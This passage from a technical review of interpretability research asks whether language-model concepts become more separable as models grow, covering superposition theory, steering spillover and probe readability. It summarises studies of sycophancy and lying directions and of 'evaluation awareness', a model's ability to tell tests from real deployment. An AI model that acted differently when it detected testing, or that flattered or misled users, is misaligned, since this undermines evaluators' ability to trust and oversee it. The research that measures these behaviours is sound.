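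The vocabulary is also almost the same size in every model of a family, so the number of token vectors stays nearly constant as width increases. The number of concepts might grow, and the token measurements cannot show what would happen to overlap if it did.

### Whether extra width brings separation or more features

Guo and colleagues studied how a model divides extra width between separating features and adding new ones. They used the same kind of toy model, with 10,000 features and an average of 50 active at once. Although all the features were equally frequent, narrow models learned vectors of similar length for some and vectors close to zero for the rest. As width increased, the model represented more features, until at a critical width it represented all of them.

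The critical width comes from a trade-off. Dropping a feature costs a fixed amount of error, whatever the width. Keeping it adds interference, which falls as width grows. When there are many features and only a small fraction are active, the two costs balance at a width of about

$$d^* \sim k \ln\frac{n}{k}$$

where $k$ is the average number of active features and $n$ is the total. The theory leaves a constant factor of order one open. For 100 active features out of 100,000, the formula gives about 700, which is narrower than almost any current language model.

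Above the critical width, error falls as $1/d$, because extra dimensions only spread out features the model already represents. Below it, error depends weakly on width, and extra dimensions also let the model represent new features, so the mean overlap can rise. For example, the smallest possible mean squared overlap is 0.0034 for 150 features at width 100 and 0.0040 for 1,000 features at width 200. Uneven feature frequencies raise the critical width, because the model adds the rarest features last.

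Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, estimated the critical width of Pythia-410M. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 dictionary entries on a middle layer, and found that 28,665 entries (*n*) were in use, about 218 (*k*) at a time. Their formula is equivalent to $k \ln(n/k)$ and gives a critical width of 1,065, just above the model's width of 1,024.

Sarkar and Deka then trained narrower "student" models to imitate Pythia-410M's output. At width 128, a student should have room for only 3,446 of the features. The students' remaining error rose as they got narrower, from 0.59 at width 1,024 to 1.32 at width 128. But linear probes could detect whether a text was in French, contained code or was about law, sport or medicine. Accuracy on these properties and one other changed by an average of 1.3 percentage points. They conclude that the narrow students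 lost thousands of fine-grained features but kept the broad ones.

The close match between the estimate and the model's real width is probably not very significant. The autoencoder could not have found more than 32,768 features, and its training settings affect how many are active at once. The student with the teacher's full width also had almost half as much error as the narrowest one, so width cannot account for all of the error. If the result holds, Pythia-410M is close to the point where extra width stops adding features and starts separating them. Comparisons that start with models of that size or smaller could then mix the two effects.

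### How many features a linear probe can read

A model can only use a feature if later layers can read it, so the number of usable features can be smaller than the number of directions that fit into the space. Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation, where the activation is a sum of feature directions, from linear accessibility, where a linear probe can recover each feature from that sum. They asked what width is enough for both when up to $k$ of $n$ features are active.

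Their construction uses random directions. If no pair overlaps by more than $\mu$, and no feature is stronger than 1, interference is at most $k\mu$. To keep the error of every reading below $\epsilon$, it is enough to have $\mu = \epsilon/k$. By the exponential formula for random directions, this needs a width proportional to

$$\frac{k^2 \ln n}{\epsilon^2}$$

They also proved that the required width must grow almost as fast as $k^2$, even with the best choice of directions and probes. With a nonlinear decoder, width proportional to $k \ln(n/k)$ is enough, which has the same form as the critical width in the toy model.

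The required width grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, so the number of features can grow exponentially with width. The required width grows much faster with the number of features active at once. For 100,000 features, an error limit of 0.5 and 99% certainty, the construction with random directions can guarantee accurate readings at width 8,192 for only about six active features. For 100 active features, it would need a width of about 2.2 million.

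Real models are not that wide, but they do not need such a strict guarantee. The guarantee covers even the worst combination of features, in which all the interference has the same sign. In the earlier example, a typical combination of 100 active features at width 8,192 caused interference of only 0.11. How much interference real models have depends largely on whether the features that occur together in real text are typical in this sense, which the theorem does not address.

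In the earlier example, a probe could read sentiment accurately although its direction overlapped with that of formality. Garg and colleagues show that the same can hold for thousands of features at once. Start with nearly perpendicular unit vectors $c_1, \dots, c_n$, plus two more, $a^*$ and $b^*$. Give feature $i$ the direction $a_i$ and read it with the probe $b_i$, where

$$a_i = c_i + \lambda a^*, \qquad b_i = c_i + \lambda b^*$$

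All the feature directions now share the component $\lambda a^*$. With $\lambda = 3$, any two of them overlap by about 0.9. But $a^*$ is nearly perpendicular to every probe, so $b_i \cdot a_j$ is close to 1 when $i = j$ and close to 0 otherwise. Each probe therefore measures almost only its own feature, provided the original vectors are close enough to perpendicular. However, ablating one of these feature directions would remove most of the component that all the others share.

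The vectors in this example have length about 3.2 instead of 1, and Garg and colleagues prove that the arrangement depends on this extra length. If the directions and the probes have length at most 1 and the reading error goes to zero, the directions must become perpendicular and each probe must line up with its own feature.

This restriction is loose for realistic errors. With lengths of at most 1 and an error of 0.1, the bound only guarantees that feature directions overlap by less than 0.55.

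### Whether larger models fill the extra room

The main objection to the second link is that a larger model may also represent more features, which would use up the extra width.

Larger models seem to have more features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an early study that included GPT-4, found that a larger model needs a larger dictionary to reach the same reconstruction error when the number of active entries is fixed. *ScopeSAE* (2026) counted 433 interpretable features in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 14,022 in Llama-3.1-8B, about 32 times as many for 16 times the parameters. The paper concludes that larger models contain more separate factors.

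Counts like these are hard to interpret because they depend on the dictionary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries on two large embedding models. Larger dictionaries recovered the same common features as smaller ones, plus more of the rarer ones. A count therefore partly reflects how many rare features the dictionary is large enough to recover. The ScopeSAE counts are also harder to compare because they come from different model families.

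The table below assumes that the objection is right and the number of features grows a lot. It uses random directions and features of strength 1. "Largest overlap" is a level that, with 99% certainty, no pair exceeds. "False detections" are absent features whose reading is above 0.5.

| Width | Features | Active at once | Typical overlap | Largest overlap | Typical interference | False detections |
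|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 100,000 | 100 | 0.018 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 280 |
| 8,192 | 100,000 | 100 | 0.011 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.3 |
| 8,192 | 10 million | 100 | 0.011 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 30 |
| 8,192 | 10 million | 267 | 0.011 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 28,000 |

Multiplying the number of features by a hundred leaves the typical overlap unchanged and raises the largest one only slightly. A model of width 8,192 would need about $10^{15}$ features for its largest overlap to match that of a model of width 3,072. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial features, similarly notes that its 16,384 random directions at width 768 interfere with one another more than trillions would at the width of a modern language model. The objection therefore mostly fails for overlap between pairs of features.

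The objection is stronger when applied to the number of features active at once. In the last row of the table, that number grows in proportion to width, and interference no longer improves. A larger model might well represent more about each sentence and so activate more features. Sparse autoencoders are little help in testing this, because in many of them the experimenter sets the number of active entries. *ScopeSAE* increased that number in proportion to width, while *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) held it constant. More features in total, more active at once, or both could explain why larger models needed larger dictionaries.

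The objection may also hold for rare features. In the toy model of Liu and colleagues, only about $d^2/2$ features could stay nearly perpendicular. By the Chinchilla fit, a model with 16 times the parameters is about three times as wide, which leaves room for about nine times as many such features, but ScopeSAE's count grew 32-fold. Both of its counts are far below $d^2/2$, which is over 8 million for the 8B Llama, but they include only the features that the method could find and interpret. If the true number outgrows $d^2/2$, larger models would have more features that are well separated and also more rare ones that overlap heavily. Removing a common concept could then get cleaner as models grow, while removing a rare one did not.

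## How related concepts overlap in small and large models

The typical overlap between unrelated features falls as $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the model's width. But a developer who removes one concept, such as flattery, will usually worry most about affecting related ones, such as warmth. Greater width may separate these much less, because a model can benefit from letting related features overlap.

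### Why overlap can help a model

Suppose two features always occur together, with the same strength $x$. A model could represent them with two perpendicular vectors of length 1, or with the same vector of length $1/\sqrt 2$ for both. Reading along the shared vector gives $x/2$ from the feature itself and $x/2$ from its partner, which add up to the correct value, $x$. Sharing takes one dimension instead of two, and the squared lengths of the features' vectors add up to 1 instead of 2.

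*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) calls this constructive interference. The same saving is available in real text, where features are only partly correlated. A model needs a total squared length of about $n$ to keep $n$ features at full length, but only $m$ to keep the $m$ strongest patterns of co-occurrence. Weight decay penalises squared length, so it favours the second solution.

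To test this, they trained the same kind of toy model as Liu and colleagues on lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia. The word "Beatles" was too rare to get a dimension nearly to itself. The network could hardly reconstruct the word when given it alone, but in real passages its reconstruction explained more than half of the variance, because other words, such as the band members' surnames, helped the network reconstruct it. This interference improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles".

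Greater width weakened these overlaps. With 200 dimensions, the word vectors formed clear clusters by meaning, such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. The vectors for the months of the year became nearly perpendicular at a width where those for the first ten Roman numerals still overlapped. So in the toy network, extra width can separate related features, but how much depends on the features and on how the network was trained.

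If overlaps come from patterns in the data, they should recur from one training run to the next. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tested this in small classifiers, with ten training runs per setting. Overlap patterns correlated between runs at 0.80 to 0.92 when the inputs had correlations spanning all the classes, but at only 0.17 to 0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated.

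There are signs of the same thing in language models. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) compared directions for 31 pairs of languages in Qwen3-4B. Most pairs with no language in common were nearly perpendicular, and the overlap that remained followed known relationships between languages. (The comparison first rescaled the space, which can itself make directions look perpendicular.)

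Some of the overlap may also be necessary for steering to work. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that forcing the directions for five personality traits to be perpendicular made steering substantially weaker. It attributes this to shared structure that the model needs to respond coherently. The final method separates only pairs that overlap by more than 0.5.

### Thirty-two semantic axes in a 3B and a 70B model

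Kozlowski and Boutyline directly compared related concepts in a small and a large model. They drew on a long tradition in psychology of asking people to rate words on scales such as soft–hard. Three factors usually explain most of the variation in these ratings: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). In the survey they used, 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words, with an average of 24 ratings per word on each scale. They analyzed 32 scales.

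They then built the equivalent data from Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B:

1. For each word, they ran four prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the residual stream over the tokens and then over the prompts.
2. For each scale, they took ten pairs of antonyms (good and bad, great and terrible, and so on) and computed a vector for each antonym in the same way. The average difference between the two sides is the semantic axis.
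3. They measured how far each word lay along each axis.

These positions correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to just over 0.8, depending on the scale, and the correlations were slightly stronger in the smaller model. The overlaps between axes also followed human associations. For example, if people tended to rate the same words as beautiful and soft, those two axes pointed in similar directions.

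Kozlowski and Boutyline next applied PCA to the 32 axes themselves. If the axes were perpendicular, each component would explain 1/32 of the variance, so the first three would explain about 9%. Instead, they explained over 45% in the 3B model and over 33% in the 70B.

These percentages put a lower limit on the overlaps, by the same argument as the Welch bound. If every axis has length 1 and the first three eigenvalues hold a share $s$ of the total, the mean squared overlap between different axes is at least

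$$\frac{32^2\left(\frac{s^2}{3} + \frac{(1-s)^2}{29}\right) - 32}{32 \times 31}$$

The table gives the square root of this as the minimum typical overlap.

| | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 3,072 | 8,192 |
| Layer used | 8 of 28 | 40 of 80 |
| Share of first three components | over 45% | over 33% |
| Minimum typical overlap of the axes | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Typical overlap of random directions | 0.018 | 0.011 |

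In both models, the related concepts overlapped at least twelve times as much as random directions would. The 70B model's axes also overlapped far more than random directions would in the 3B model, which is much narrower.

### What the drop from 45% to 33% can show

The hypothesis predicts a drop, but this one is much too large to come from the $1/\sqrt d$ law. With 32 random directions, the first three components would explain roughly 11% of the variance at width 3,072 and 10% at width 8,192. The two models must differ either in how they represent related concepts or in how well their axes were measured.

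Measurement could account for the whole difference between the models. Suppose the two models arrange the concepts identically, but a third of each axis's squared length in the 70B model is unrelated to the other axes. All the overlaps then shrink by a third, and the share of the first three components falls from 45% to $\frac{2}{3} \times 45\% + \frac{1}{3} \times 9.4\% \approx 33\%$. The unrelated part might be real, such as whatever distinguishes being wise from being good, or it might be noise from using only ten antonym pairs. PCA cannot distinguish the two. Building each axis twice, from separate sets of antonyms, would show how much of the unrelated part was noise.

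Layer depth is another possible explanation. Kozlowski and Boutyline used layers at 30% of the depth of the 3B model and 50% of the depth of the 70B, where the semantic structure emerged clearly in each. But overlap can change a lot between layers of the same model. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) computed one direction for agreeing with a user who is right and another for agreeing with a user who is wrong. In Qwen3-30B, the overlap between the two was about 0.99 in the early layers, 0.6 at layer 20 and 0.07 at layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 35.

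The same sequence appeared in models from 4B to 70B. Measuring a small model at a layer before the split and a large model at a layer after it would make the large model look far more separable, even though both went through the same stages. The bias could also go the other way. *Capsule Lens* (2026) found that text concepts became more entangled in the later layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, especially concepts about individual words. The 45% and 33% figures would be much easier to interpret alongside the same measurement at every layer.

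Kozlowski and Boutyline got similar results from Qwen3 1.7B and 32B. The low-dimensional structure is therefore less likely to be specific to Llama, but comparing two models per family is still weak evidence for a trend with size.

A few other studies suggest that representations do spread out somewhat as models grow. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that the variance of emotion vectors was more spread out in a 27B model than in a 2B one. In all six model variants, the vectors matched human ratings of valence (pleasant or unpleasant) at 0.71 to 0.78. They matched ratings of arousal (calm or excited) at 0.36 to 0.67, and this match rose with size. The variance may spread out partly because larger models represent arousal better, which makes valence less dominant. If so, emotions in larger models would share a richer structure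 rather than each having a separate direction.

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) studied puzzles in which the model must infer an unstated intermediate concept. Gemma 2 27B had a few components that represented this concept fairly independently of the type of question, while the 2B version had only weak, noisy versions of them. *Don't Ask* (2026) studied models' ratings of their own states and found more mixed results. Larger models' ratings of different concepts, such as wellbeing and focus, were less correlated, but with size the ratings became more specific to the concept being rated for some concepts and less specific for others.

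The main dimension seems to be the same at every model size. In an earlier study, *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025), Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline examined the vectors that models assign to tokens before the first layer. Good–bad was the strongest scale on the first component in every model.

Concepts can still vary together when the angles between their axes are wider. When Kozlowski and Boutyline applied PCA to the positions of the 360 words instead of to the axes, the first three components explained over 70% of the variance in both models. People often call the same things good and beautiful, so words' positions on those two axes would be correlated even if the axes were perpendicular.

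### Spillover when steering one axis

Kozlowski and Boutyline then tested whether these overlaps affect behaviour. They asked the models whether they associated a word, such as "piano", more with one antonym or the other, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. While the model processed the word, they added a multiple of one semantic axis to the residual stream:

$$w' = w + 0.33\,\|w\|\,\hat f$$

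Here $w$ is the residual stream at the word's tokens and $\hat f$ is the axis scaled to length 1. The added vector was therefore a third as long as $w$. This strength changed the answers without making them incoherent. They steered each axis in both directions and measured how the answers changed on the other 31 scales. Spillover occurs when, for example, pushing "piano" towards beautiful also makes the model more likely to call it soft.

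In both models, spillover was roughly proportional to the overlap between the two axes. This is good evidence that the overlaps affect how the models work. Some of the spillover may be reasonable, though, since a person who learned that something was beautiful might also expect it to be pleasant.

Spillover was much smaller in the 70B model, as the hypothesis predicts. But the on-target effects were also much smaller, and the two models differed roughly tenfold in how strongly they responded to steering. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore attribute the reduced spillover more to resistance to steering than to independent features. For example, steering might move the intended answer by 30 percentage points and a related one by 9 in a small model, but by 3 and 0.9 in a large one. The large model would have a tenth of the spillover, but spillover would be 30% of the intended effect in both models,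 so a developer who wants a given on-target effect would be no better off.

Larger models were also harder to steer in other experiments, but two details of this one could exaggerate the larger model's resistance. First, it measures changes in probability. An increase in log-odds that raises a probability from 50% to 73% raises one of 99% only to 99.6%. In Qwen3 1.7B, many spillovers clustered near zero for this reason, and the clustering disappeared when Kozlowski and Boutyline used log-odds. If the 70B Llama gives more confident answers than the 3B, it will seem more resistant.

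The edit may also have come too late in the 70B model. It changed only the word's own tokens, halfway through the model's layers. By then, the model may already have copied much of the relevant information to the later tokens where it forms its answer. Steering at several depths in both models would test this.

A ratio of on-target to off-target effects avoids some of these problems. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered three behaviours, divided the change in the intended behaviour by the larger of the changes in the other two, and averaged this ratio over layers.

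| Behaviour steered | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a wrong user | 26 | 23 | 7 |
| Agreeing with a correct user | 7 | 17 | 8 |
| Praising the user | 11 | 22 | 37 |

Within the Qwen family, the larger model was more selective for two behaviours and slightly less selective for the third. The exact selectivity ratios are not very informative, because a ratio becomes very large when the off-target effect is close to zero.

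### Shared attention heads for sycophancy and lying

Two concepts can also share the attention heads that write their directions into the residual stream. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared the heads involved in sycophancy with those involved in lying in twelve models, from 1.5B to 72B parameters.

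In the sycophancy prompts, a user proposed an answer to a trivia question and asked whether it was correct. The lying prompts were questions about whether a statement was true or false. For each task, Pandey ranked the heads by how much their output differed between correct and incorrect claims, and kept the top few (15 of the 208 heads in Gemma-2-2B, for example, and 72 of the 5,120 in the largest models). The two lists shared 40% to 87% of their heads, whereas chance would produce an overlap of about one head. The overlap showed no clear trend by model size. It was 13 of 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B, 16 of 40 in the 14B Phi-4, and 57 of 72 in Llama-3.1-70B.

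Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%. So heads used in two tasks may be essential to only one.

Pandey also computed difference-in-means directions for the two tasks in six of the models. The last column below shows the 95th percentile of overlap when the labels were shuffled.

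| Model | Overlap of sycophancy and lying directions | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 | 0.44 |

The two smallest models have the highest overlaps, but the 32B model has the third highest. Within the Qwen2.5 family, a 21-fold increase in parameters reduced the overlap by a factor of only 1.2. The Chinchilla fit predicts that a model with 21 times as many parameters would be about 3.3 times as wide, which would make random overlaps 1.8 times smaller. The shuffled values are far higher than random directions would give, probably because a few high-variance directions dominate the noise. Any trend in the raw overlaps is therefore hard to separate from a trend in the noise. This part of the study includes no models larger than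 32B.

Sycophancy and lying are an unusual pair because their directions have almost the same meaning. The "sycophancy" direction separates prompts in which the user is wrong from prompts in which the user is right, so it largely represents whether a claim is wrong. Removing it makes models more sycophantic. In Gemma-2-27B, the sycophancy rate rose from 10.5% to 100%. A model of any width would gain little from separate directions for "the user's claim is false" and "this statement is false".

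When models agreed with opinions on contested claims that have no factual answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, many of the same heads ranked highly, but they wrote in a different direction. Its overlap with the factual direction was below 0.14 in every model tested. Silencing the heads common to all three tasks changed agreement with opinions only slightly, and not consistently up or down. Concepts can therefore share heads without sharing a direction, and it may be possible to remove one direction without affecting a behaviour that uses the same heads.

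Training can change how closely two concepts are coupled without changing the model's size. Pandey fine-tuned Mistral-7B to contradict users who were wrong. Before this training, removing the sycophancy direction did not weaken the model's distinction between true and false statements, but afterwards the same removal weakened it by 18%. A researcher comparing small and large models that were fine-tuned differently could easily mistake an effect like this for an effect of size.

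### Whether 1,036 concept vectors are distinct

Two estimated directions that overlap heavily may be noisy versions of a single direction. Scherbakov and colleagues checked for this in their 1,036 concept vectors. In Qwen3-8B, for instance, the vector for warmth (versus coldness) overlapped by 0.943 with the one for empathy (versus indifference) and by 0.850 with care (versus harm). The warmth vector's median overlap with all the other concepts was 0.163.

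Their test works as follows:

1. Split each concept's stories into two halves, with 500 stories for each side of the contrast, and compute a vector from each half.
2. Use the overlap between the two halves to estimate how noisy the vector from the full set is.
3. Find the nearest other concept, comparing vectors from different halves so that shared noise cannot make them look more similar.
4. Divide the distance to that neighbour by the distance expected from noise alone, measuring both as the sine of an angle.

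Vectors estimated from the two halves of a typical concept's data overlapped by about 0.995. Two vectors estimated from full sets, which have twice the data, would overlap by about 0.9975, so the sine of the angle between them would be 0.07. Warmth and empathy overlap by 0.943, which gives a sine of 0.33, nearly five times as large. This ratio was above 2.4 for every concept in all three models that Scherbakov and colleagues tested, so even the closest neighbours are different directions.

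Two vectors can be distinguishable but far from separable. For example, removing the warmth direction from the empathy vector would leave only a third of the empathy vector's length. The full set of 1,036 vectors is also highly redundant, with only about ten effective dimensions by the participation ratio. This implies a typical overlap of around 0.31, about twenty times the value for random directions at width 4,096. The strongest dimension, again good versus bad, accounts for 23% to 25% of the variance in each model.

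The overlaps between concepts are similar across model families. For each concept, Scherbakov and colleagues listed its overlaps with the other 1,035 and compared the lists from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. The median rank correlation was 0.987. This similarity would be expected if the overlaps reflect associations in text, which all the models learn. However, the vectors for every model came from the same stories, so quirks of those stories could also make the overlaps similar.

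All of these models have 8 or 9 billion parameters, so the test cannot show whether the overlaps shrink with size. The method would suit that question well, though, because it estimates noise separately from overlap. Running it at several depths in the 1B, 8B and 70B Llama models would show whether the overlap between warmth and empathy shrinks as models grow or stays at around 0.94.

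## Whether concepts are easier to read from larger models

Related concepts overlap heavily in both small and large models, but a linear probe can often still read an individual concept. Readability is the easiest kind of separability to measure, and some studies report that it improves with model size. It is also easy to overestimate in large models, because the extra dimensions give a probe more ways to succeed by chance.

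### Truth in three sizes of Llama 2

The claim that larger models represent truth more abstractly goes back to *The Geometry of Truth* by Marks and Tegmark (2023). They ran simple statements that were clearly true or false through Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and recorded the residual stream at the full stop. Each set of statements followed one template, such as locating a city ("The city of [city] is in [country]"), translating a Spanish word or comparing two numbers.

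A probe trained and tested on one template might rely on something that only correlates with truth in that template. For example, it could label "The city of Paris is in France" as true because the two names are closely associated, and then make the same judgment about "The city of Paris is not in France", which is false. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained probes on some templates and tested them on others.

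In the 7B model, number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true comparisons separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, true and false statements of both kinds separated along a common direction. Probes also transferred better in the two larger models. In those models, probes trained only on both kinds of number comparison classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy.

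This is good evidence of a more general representation of truth, but it comes from three models in one family. A similar progression occurs across the layers of the 13B model. Its truth directions for city statements and their negations are opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, then aligned. As with the semantic axes in the previous section, models of different sizes may differ partly because they are at different stages of this progression at the chosen layer.

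### Knowledge, training and truth directions

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) looked for a single truth direction in each of fourteen small models, using pairs of sentences that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The method subtracts the activations within each pair and takes the direction along which the differences are largest. The table compares this direction with a full linear probe on held-out pairs. Each score is an AUROC, the probability that a random true statement gets a higher reading than a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. "Facts recalled" is the share of 200 facts that the model completed correctly.

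| Model | Facts recalled | Single direction | Full probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28% | 0.705 | 0.762 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38% | 0.831 | 0.882 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36% | 0.690 | 0.831 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42% | 0.785 | 0.903 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 36% | 0.777 | 0.875 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 34% | 0.876 | 0.883 |

Truth is easier to read from larger models in both the Qwen and Llama families, but the larger models also know more of the facts. A model that doesn't know a fact has little basis for representing a statement about it as true or false. Instruction tuning, which doesn't change a model's width, also raised Gemma 2 2B's single-direction score by 0.10, about as much as the score rose from the 1B to the 3B Llama.

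Longer training has a similar effect. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) tested saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B with a probe for whether the preceding statements were true. The probe's AUROC was 0.38 before training, 0.67 after 10,000 steps and 0.83 at the end. If a large model has trained for longer than a small one, its concepts could be easier to read for that reason alone.

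They also propose that models learn to track truth because false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled as not having happened about twice as often as they would be if the labels were independent. A model that can tell whether a text has been reliable so far can therefore predict the rest better.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of two statements that were either both correct or both random. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500. In a simplified version, the model's stored answer and the answer in the text enter the residual stream with opposite signs. If the two match, they cancel and leave a shorter vector, and a normalisation step turns this difference in length into a difference in direction. The researchers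 found no evidence that normalisation plays this role in Pythia-6.9B, so truth may become linearly readable in another way in real models.

Larger models may also have more than one usable truth direction. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) searched for sets of up to five perpendicular directions for which ablating any positive mixture would change the model's answer to a true statement from "Yes" to "No". With five directions, this worked 27% of the time in Gemma 2 2B and 97% in Gemma 2 9B. In Qwen2.5, it worked 65% of the time at 3B and 100% at 7B and 14B. However, a direction that only made the model more inclined to answer "Yes" would also pass this test, so some of these may not be truth directions.

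### Evaluation awareness from 0.27B to 70B

The most direct claim about size concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, studied 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They followed the method of *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, a study of one 70B Llama:

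1. At each layer, compute a difference-in-means direction from 203 artificial examples that contrast testing with deployment.
2. Take 400 new prompts, half from tests and half from real use, and average each prompt's reading along the direction over its tokens.
3. Compute the AUROC at every layer. The model's score is the distance from 0.5 at the best layer.

The scores rose with size across four model families, and Chaudhary and colleagues describe the rise as a power law that could forecast the awareness of larger models. They show a smoothed trend line but give no exponent. The score cannot exceed 0.5, so a power law could not continue for long. A consistently backwards reading also counts as a success. By this measure, Ravfogel's untrained Pythia model would have scored 0.12 for awareness of truth.

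Picking the best layer favours deeper models, but probably not by much. If the readings were random and the layers independent, the best of 32 layers would typically score about 0.07 and the best of 80 about 0.08. A more serious problem is that Chaudhary and colleagues left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, on the grounds that they may have been trained on benchmark data. They list only ten other models.

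In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) applied nearly the same method to eleven models, including six sizes of Qwen2.5. In the table, depth runs from 0 at the start of the model to 1 at the end. The last column is each model's accuracy (chance is 0.5) when Manek asked it directly whether each prompt came from a test.

| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
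|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 0.560 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 0.475 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 0.590 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 0.508 |
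| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 0.515 |

As model size increases, readability fluctuates in Qwen and falls steadily in Gemma 2. The most readable model is the 1B Llama, which did no better than chance when asked and gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts. Manek found no sign that the Qwen models had memorised the test prompts, which weakens the case for excluding those models. Most of the models here differ from those Chaudhary and colleagues tested, so the original trend may still hold for their models, but it isn't general.

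The choice of best layer also raises doubt about what the probes detect. By Manek's definitions, the best layer of the 14B Qwen is the input to the first of its 48 layers, where each token's vector depends only on which token it is. The direction there can reflect only the answer tokens in the 203 examples, and a prompt's score can depend only on which words it contains. The AUROC of 0.754 at that point therefore shows that the two sets of prompts use different words, but not that the model has detected that it is being tested.

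In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested for a similar problem in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests classified 99% of the benchmark questions as tests. But it also classified 94.5% of user requests as tests when Devbunova rewrote them in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice. It classified every conversational prompt from a test dataset as an ordinary request. Retraining the probe on test prompts and user requests in both formats cut the false alarms to 7%, and the probe then detected all the conversational test prompts. The retrained probe may still have learned to recognise the source datasets, since the prompts used to train it and those used to evaluate it came from the same four datasets.

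### Why a wider model gives a probe more room

Suppose that $N$ $d$-dimensional activations are randomly labelled with two classes. Cover's counting theorem (1965) gives the chance that a flat boundary through the origin can separate the classes perfectly, assuming the activations are in general position (any $d$ of them are linearly independent). Let $C(N,d)$ be the number of labellings that such a boundary can separate.

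1. Add one more point. Each separable labelling of the first $N$ points remains separable with at least one label for the new point.
2. Both labels work exactly when the boundary can pass through the new point, because a tiny tilt then puts the point on either side.
3. Forcing the boundary through a point uses up one dimension, so both labels work for $C(N,d-1)$ of the labellings.

Therefore $C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1)$. Since a single point has two separable labellings,

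$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

Dividing by the $2^N$ possible labellings gives the probability that $N-1$ fair coin tosses produce at most $d-1$ heads. This probability is 1 when $N$ is at most $d$ and one half when $N = 2d$. For large $d$, it drops sharply from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around $N = 2d$.

With 5,000 randomly labelled texts, the chance that a linear probe can fit the labels perfectly is below one in $10^{30}$ at the width of the 1B Llama (2,048) but almost 1 at the width of the 3B (3,072). Training accuracy would then wrongly suggest that only the larger model represents a concept behind the labels. Many studies use so few texts that training accuracy is uninformative at any model size. Vicidomini's 500 sentences, for example, are fewer than the 896 dimensions of the narrowest model, so a probe could fit any labelling perfectly in all fourteen models.

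A difference-in-means direction is less flexible than a trained probe, but it also fits noise. If the two sides have $n$ texts each and differ only by noise spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, the direction's AUROC on the texts used to compute it is about $\Phi(\sqrt{d/n})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 250 texts on each side, this AUROC is 0.97 at width 896 and above 0.999 at width 4,096. The effect would be weaker in real activations, which concentrate their variance in fewer dimensions.

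### Held-out data, shuffled labels and transfer

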